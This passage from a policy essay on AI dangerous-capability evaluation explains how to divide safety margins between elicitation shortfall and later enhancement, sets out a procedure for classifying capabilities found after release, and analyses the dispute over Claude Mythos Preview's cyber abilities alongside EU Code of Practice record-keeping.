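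The weights will still work after three years, so the choice of 36 months needs a reason. The period could end when other freely available models are likely to be just as capable, because from then on this model adds little to what an attacker can do. The growth rate also matters much more over the longer period. If the true rate is 0.15 doublings a month rather than 0.1, the six-month factor rises only from 1.5 to 1.9, but the 36-month factor rises from 12 to 42. But there may be a limit to how much people can get from one set of weights. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves each year, the three-year factor is only about 4.3.

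Modified versions of a downloadable model would also be hard to test. Heim and Koessler point out that people fine-tune the same pre-trained model many times, and that other companies often do it. They give this as a reason not to keep recalculating a model's training compute, but it also makes re-testing harder, because the original developer may not know that a version exists.

A developer loses control of a hosted model if someone steals it. Anthropic included headroom in version 2.2 for a model that someone steals and improves "in the months following testing". But a thief can keep improving the model after the next test, when the developer's allowance has expired. A developer worried about theft therefore needs a second calculation with a longer period. If the model passes with a six-month allowance but fails with a 36-month one, its safety depends on keeping the weights secure.

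### What a single factor hides

The main drawback of a single allowance is that when the estimate turns out wrong, nobody learns why. For the original four-hour model, a single factor of 3 for one year gives an estimate of 12 hours. If the model reaches 20 hours instead, it may have already been able to manage 10 hours on the day of the test, with new methods doubling that, or it may have managed only 6 hours, as everyone thought, with new methods more than tripling that.

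The first case calls for better tests, and the second for a higher forecast or more frequent testing. METR (2024) proposed asking another team to beat the original score, which can help to tell the cases apart if the team uses only methods that were available on the day of the original test. A developer with a single allowance can still hire another team, but has no separate estimate of the shortfall to compare with that team's result.

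A single factor is also hard to adapt to a different period. The factor of 3 consists of 1.5 for shortfall and 2 for a year of enhancement. The shortfall is present from the first day and doesn't grow with time. Over six months, it stays at 1.5 and the enhancement falls to √2, so the right factor is about 2.1. Someone who knew only the total might take its square root and get 1.7, which is too low. Over three years, the right factor is 1.5 × 2³ = 12 if growth stays steady, but cubing the total gives 27.

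A fixed factor can even reward a developer's poor testing with a lower estimate. If careful testers find 6 hours and careless ones find 4, multiplying both scores by 3 gives 18 hours and 12. The careful team should use a factor of 2, but it can justify this only if it knows how much of the original 3 was for shortfall.

Outsiders also struggle to interpret an undivided margin. Google DeepMind (2025) still builds its safety framework on "early-warning evaluations", whose alert thresholds include a buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the company 25% on explaining how it accounts for later enhancements. The reviewers had to infer what the "safety buffer" probably covers, and they asked for the forecasts behind it.

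### Who should use which

One allowance makes the most sense for a hosted model that the developer tests regularly by a consistent method. The developer makes one dated prediction and can check it against the next test. In version 2.2, Anthropic asked for this kind of forecast, an informal estimate of how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round. It also admitted that the effects of later modification and theft were very difficult to estimate. A company that can barely estimate the total gains little by splitting it into two guesses, especially if the two might overlap or leave a gap. If the total is wrong, a new measurement will replace it within months.

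Two allowances are better for a downloadable model. The developer decides only once whether to release the weights, so it needs to know as exactly as possible what the model can already do. It also has to forecast several years ahead, usually from shorter records, and must remove the shortfall from those records to forecast properly. Regulators who compare companies also have reason to ask for two figures, because otherwise a company with poor tests and a company that expects rapid progress could report the same margin.

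The developer of a hosted model can get some of the benefits of both by using a single allowance for its decisions and, once a year, paying an independent team to improve on an old score using only the methods and budget available on the day of the test. If the team raised the four-hour score to 6 hours and the model eventually reached 12 hours, the developer would know that the shortfall accounted for a factor of 1.5 and later methods for a factor of 2.

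## Classifying a capability found after release

Suppose a company tests a model in March, before release, and it scores 20% on a cybersecurity test. In November, a customer shows that the model can reach 60%. The company should decide whether the model now needs stronger safeguards based on the 60% alone, without waiting to learn where the gain came from. But it also has to find out whether its March test missed something, because it has probably tested other models the same way.

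### The procedure

Evaluators can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. No published standard sets out these steps, which follow from the definitions and the worksheet above.

1. Recover the snapshot, the frozen copy of the weights, harness, settings and budgets from the March test. Check that the weights are the ones the company released.
2. Repeat the March test several times with nothing changed. The spread of the scores shows how large a gain has to be before it means anything. If the average is far from 20%, the test has changed or the March run had a fault, and the testers need to find out which.
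3. Rerun the test with the old methods and the largest budget that the reference point allows.
4. Apply the new technique to the old weights, with the same budget as in step 3.
5. Find out when the attacker in the reference point could first have used the technique on this model. The answer might be the date of a paper, of a free tool, or of the developer's own fine-tuning service.
6. Assign the gain, using the table below.
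7. Record it once, under one heading, with its baseline and endpoint.

| What produces the gain | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in the March run | Shortfall |
| A larger budget, within the reference point | Shortfall |
| A larger budget, beyond the reference point | Neither, until attackers can afford it; then enhancement |
| A technique the attacker could have used in March | Shortfall |
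| A technique the attacker could only use later | Enhancement |
| An update to the released model's weights | Enhancement |
| A new model | Neither |

Testers try the larger budget before the new technique because new harnesses often use more tokens. If they compared the old harness at 2.5 million tokens with the new one at 50 million, they would credit the new harness with gains that the old one could have made with the same budget.

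The old weights haven't changed since March, but a model run in a harness with web access can look up a solution published since then. The reruns should therefore be offline, or use only pages from before the test.

In Step 4, a harness tuned for a newer model may not suit the old weights, so the test could understate their capability. But testers who adjust the harness while looking at the test answers will get a score that is too high. *MetaVul* (2026), a system that searches for better harnesses for detecting software flaws, tunes each harness on one set of examples, freezes it, and then tries it on unseen examples, both with the model used in the search and with a different one. Testers could similarly spend a few days adapting the new harness to the old weights on practice tasks, then freeze it before the real test.

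The testers don't need to settle whether the ability was latent, because the answer doesn't determine which allowance the gain belongs in. If the company has lost the snapshot, nobody can reliably separate the causes, and testers can use the gain only to size a single allowance for the whole gap.

### When the weights and the harness have both changed

Now suppose that the developer fine-tuned the model over the summer, and that the customer reached 60% with the updated weights in a new harness. A larger budget alone made no difference. The testers run all four combinations (the scores are invented):

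| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 35% |
| Updated weights | 30% | 60% |

Changing the harness and updating the weights together add 40 points, but how much of the gain is attributed to each depends on which comes first. Changing the harness first adds 15 points, and updating the weights then adds 25. If the weights are updated first, they add 10 points and the harness adds 30.

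One solution is to average the two orders, which gives the harness 22.5 points and the weights 17.5. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a gain that several contributors produced together. By themselves, the harness adds 15 points and the weights add 10. Together they add another 15, called the *interaction*:

60 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 15

The average assigns half of the interaction to each change, which assumes that both orders are equally relevant and that neither change should get more of the credit.

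Reporting 15, 10 and 15 separately is often better, especially if some people can get one change without the other. If the March weights are public, anyone can use them in the new harness and score 35%. Someone who knew only the average split would add 22.5 to 20 and expect 42.5%, a score that none of the four combinations produces.

An interaction can also be negative. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had models look for security flaws in a real codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. They compared a minimal prompt with an engineered one that included a list of flaw types and advice on avoiding false alarms. These are the average numbers of confirmed flaws per run for two of the models:

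| | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 |

The better prompt added 41 flaws for GLM-5.1 but only 6.5 for GPT-5.5. The interaction is −34.5, so the gains from the better prompt and the stronger model largely overlap. Averaging the prompt's effect across the two models gives about 24 flaws, which is far from the result for either. Qian and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the same five models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score by 26 points but Gemini's by only 11, and Gemini did slightly worse with them on two of the four tests.

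The flaw counts are rough. Each is an average of two runs, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a model's result with the minimal prompt can shift by a third between runs. The two models also ran in different agent software, so the difference between the rows isn't due only to their weights.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple gains because they combine the errors in four scores. If each score in the invented example came from 100 tasks and the errors were independent, the 95% margin on the 15-point interaction would be about ±18 points. With 400 tasks per score, it would be about ±9. Using the same tasks for all four combinations usually narrows the margin. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If gains multiply, the harness's factor of 1.75 and the weights' factor of 1.5 would give a combined score of 52.5%, leaving only 7.5 points unexplained.

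Dates can settle the order in which to count the two changes. Suppose the harness method was on the reference point's list in March and the attacker could have built it then, but the updated weights came out in August. The best score attainable in March was 35%, so the elicitation shortfall is 35 − 20 = 15 points. The post-release enhancement is 60 − 35 = 25 points, including the whole interaction, which nobody could have obtained before August. The average split would assign 22.5 points to elicitation shortfall, although the testers could have found only 15. If the harness method had also appeared after March, all 40 points would be enhancement.

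Two teams working separately can easily count an interaction twice. The testers might measure the harness's effect on the current weights and report a shortfall of 30 points, while the forecasters measure the update's effect in the current harness and report an enhancement of 25. Adding both to the March score gives 75%, but the model reaches only 60%. If each team measures its change against the March set-up, they report 15 and 10 points, and the total is only 45%.

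### How much of Claude Mythos Preview's success was due to the harness?

A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to apply the procedure to a real case. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in cybersecurity, while sceptics argued that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws with a better harness.

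Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, is a good example. If a better harness would have let it match Mythos Preview, people had underestimated Opus 4.6, and the difference between the two models belongs in one of Opus 4.6's two allowances. If the difference came from Mythos Preview's weights, it belongs in neither allowance.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding flaws in software from developing exploits, programs that use a known flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. People in the dispute often confused these two abilities.

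For exploits, the evidence suggests that the capability comes from the model's weights. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which covers 41 past flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. All models had the same harness and 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview built a complete exploit for 21 of the flaws, and no other model built any. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. Both had the same prompts, harness and two-hour limit.

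A harness built for an older model might narrow the gap. Only one other model on the ExploitBench scoreboard produced any complete exploits, and it produced two, only in a proprietary harness. A harness would have to add far more than that to explain the difference between 0 and 21. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a smaller gap on a simulated 32-step attack, where Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, with up to 100 million tokens each. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

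The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser early in 2026, and Mythos Preview then found 271. But the harness changed as well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that after fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported in February, Mozilla built its own harness, which lets a model write and run tests to check its suspicions. It credits the improvement to both better models and better ways of using them. Putting the counts in a two-by-two table shows what is missing:

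| | Anthropic's work in February | Mozilla's later harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Mozilla gives no count |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla gives no count | 271 |

Mozilla did run Opus 4.6 in the new harness before it had Mythos Preview, and it describes the number of flaws the model found as impressive. It also gives a partial breakdown of the 423 security fixes it shipped in April. Apart from the 271, 41 came from outside reports and 111 were found internally. About a third of those 111, or roughly 37, came from running other models in the new harness.

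Putting 37 in the empty cell would be a mistake. Mozilla doesn't report how long it ran the other models, and those models may have searched code where Mythos Preview had already found the easier flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes had also risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, so part of the increase came before the jump in April.

Epoch AI reports that serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending also changed, because Project Glasswing's credits paid for a lot of searching. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same budget.

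### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The best-known evidence for the harness comes from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a security company that builds such systems. Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the faulty part of the code, and all eight spotted the flaw.

This is weak evidence that they could have found the flaw by themselves, because Fort had already picked out the right function and explained what it did. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection. Fort also published a follow-up in which six models looked at both the faulty code and the repaired version, three times each. All six flagged the faulty code every time, but three of them also flagged the repaired code every time, so those three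 didn't distinguish the flaw from its repair. Only one model got every run right.

A later experiment in Fort's *System Over Model* was more convincing. It used a simple harness that checks every file in a codebase and then has the model review its own findings several times. On the full 1,653-line file, GPT-OSS-120B, a small open-weight model, found the flaw in all three runs, and it raised no false alarm about it in three runs on the repaired file. Three other small models found the flaw in two of three runs and also raised no false alarm about it on the repaired file.

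Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano over about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the most promising 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer has confirmed at least one of them. All the experiments cost under $100 in total. But Fort built the harness after Anthropic had published the original flaw, and tuned its prompts for the same broad type of bug. He also expects it to miss many of the more complicated flaws AISLE has found with its full system.

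Some evidence from that full system predates the announcement. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, cites an April 2026 update of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. OpenSSL credited AISLE with five of the flaws and Anthropic with one of the same five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE used widely available models. The credits are public, but they depend on where each company looked and how much it spent, so they can't show what Mythos Preview would have found with equal effort.

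There is also evidence that the model itself improved. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But only one of the five issues that Mythos Preview reported in curl turned out to be a security flaw, and it was minor. Curl is a heavily checked program for transferring data, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that much of Mythos Preview's advantage may come from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

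### A provisional verdict

Even the snapshot caused confusion in this case. AISI's first test had Mythos Preview completing one of its two simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts and never completing the other. A month later, AISI reported 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 for a newer version, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* recounts. This looks like a post-release enhancement. But Epoch AI explains that the weaker results came from an early internal version, and that the stronger version was the one Project Glasswing members had received on 7 April. The released weights hadn't improved in that month. Anyone who used the earlier score for the released model was relying on a test of different weights. (With only ten attempts each, some of the difference could also be chance.)

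For exploits, I would put the gain over Opus 4.6 mostly down to new weights, so it belongs in neither of that model's allowances.

Some of the increase in flaw finding probably came from better harnesses and more spending, but nobody can yet tell how much. Any part that came from the harness is probably an elicitation shortfall for Opus 4.6. AISLE had been running its system since mid-2025, so the general approach existed before Opus 4.6 came out, and ten experienced programmers could probably have built something similar in three months. They would not have had Mozilla's existing test infrastructure or daily feedback from Firefox's engineers, so the part of the gain that depended on these falls outside the shortfall. If the attacker in the reference point has $100,000, any gain that took millions of dollars of searching also falls outside it.

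A firm verdict would need these runs:

- Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in both harnesses, on the same copy of Firefox from before the February fixes. A model can't find a flaw that somebody has already repaired.
- The same comparison with equal numbers of tokens and then with equal spending. Fort guesses that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, in which case equal spending would give Opus 4.6 five times as many tokens.
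- Several repeats without web access, with reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report.

The reviewers should compare the individual flaws as well as the totals. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security flaws across 24 combinations of model and software, and 14.3% of them were found by only one model. Two models with equal totals may therefore have found different flaws. Their study, published in October 2026, included Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, so outsiders could still run the older model months after the dispute began.

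If Opus 4.6 found 200 flaws in Mozilla's harness, the original 22 would have greatly understated what it could do. If it found 40, most of the difference would come from Mythos Preview's weights. (Both results are invented.)

### What follows from the verdict

A shortfall casts doubt on the results for every other model that the company tested in the same way. The company should rerun those tests, starting with the models that came closest to a danger threshold, and increase the shortfall allowance for any model it can't retest. If the cause was an enhancement, the March result is still a valid record of what was possible in March. The company should try the new technique on its other released models and check whether its forecast allowed for a gain of that size. If the gain comes from a new model, the old model's allowances stay the same.

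The classification also matters under the EU Code of Practice. Measure 7.6 lists a change in the model and an inaccurate assessment as separate grounds for updating the report that a company gives the AI Office. In either case, Measure 1.2 also requires a full new risk assessment, although the company needn't repeat the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. After an elicitation shortfall, fewer of the old test results will be fit for reuse.

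The timing differs too. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. In the two-by-two example, the 15 points that the testers missed make the March assessment inaccurate, and the company has to correct it once it finds out. The fine-tuning was a deliberate change, so the company should have assessed it before releasing the new weights in August. If it had used only the old harness, it would have seen a rise from 20% to 30% and might have considered the update minor, even though the same weights score 60% in the new harness.

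### Incentives and records

A company has reasons to attribute an ability its testing missed to a new technique, which sounds like something nobody could have foreseen. Admitting a shortfall suggests that its testing fell below the state of the art that the Code requires, and raises doubts about its other models. Under Measure 1.3, the company must also review whether it has followed its own safety framework, and plan remedies if it may fall short again.

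The danger in relabelling the gain is that the company then treats the technique as a one-off surprise and increases neither allowance.

The rule on deliberate changes creates the opposite incentive. A company that wants to release an update quickly could argue that the update doesn't need a new assessment because it only brings out what the model could already do. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that companies will always favor the same classification.

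Companies sometimes disclose their own mistakes, as Anthropic did when it reported that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques. Outsiders have interests too, as the Mythos dispute shows. Anthropic sells models and AISLE sells a system built around them, so each benefits if people credit the part it supplies. Epoch AI also cautions that the Project Glasswing partners who praised Mythos Preview had received free credits.

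Good records make it harder for anyone to choose an answer because it is convenient. The snapshot should include the test tasks and full logs as well as the weights, harness, settings and budgets. Storage is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. Keeping old software working is harder. Every extra copy of the weights could also be stolen, so an outside reviewer might run the snapshot on the company's own servers instead of taking a copy.

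The Code's recitals call for keeping track of information relevant to serious incidents beforehand, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. The same reasoning applies to test records, which may be lost by the time a company discovers, months later, that the test missed something.

The list of techniques in the reference point also needs a fixed date, or a company could later remove an embarrassing technique. The company could prove the date without revealing the list by publishing cryptographic hashes of the list and its snapshot on the day of the assessment. A hash is a short code that anyone can later use to check that a file hasn't changed. Fort published a hash of his report on a FreeBSD flaw that was still undisclosed.

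Outside reviewers should be able to run tests as well as read about them. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's researchers checked the results and transcripts. Such a check can show whether a company followed its stated method, but not what the model would have done in a better harness. To find that out, reviewers need access to the snapshot and enough computing power for steps 2 to 4. They should also determine for themselves when the technique became available, rather than rely on the company's account, because that date may decide the verdict.

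Each gain then gets one entry in the record, with the scores before and after, the runs that support it, the date of the technique and the allowance it belongs to. If new evidence changes the classification, the company should move the entry rather than add another. In the two-by-two example, if someone discovered that the attacker couldn't have built the harness in March, the 15 points would move from shortfall to enhancement and the total would still be 40.

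A regulator could also decide in advance how to handle missing records, for example by presuming that the tests missed the gain unless the company can produce the snapshot and show otherwise. This would sometimes blame testers for missing a technique that was new, but it would give companies a reason to keep the evidence.
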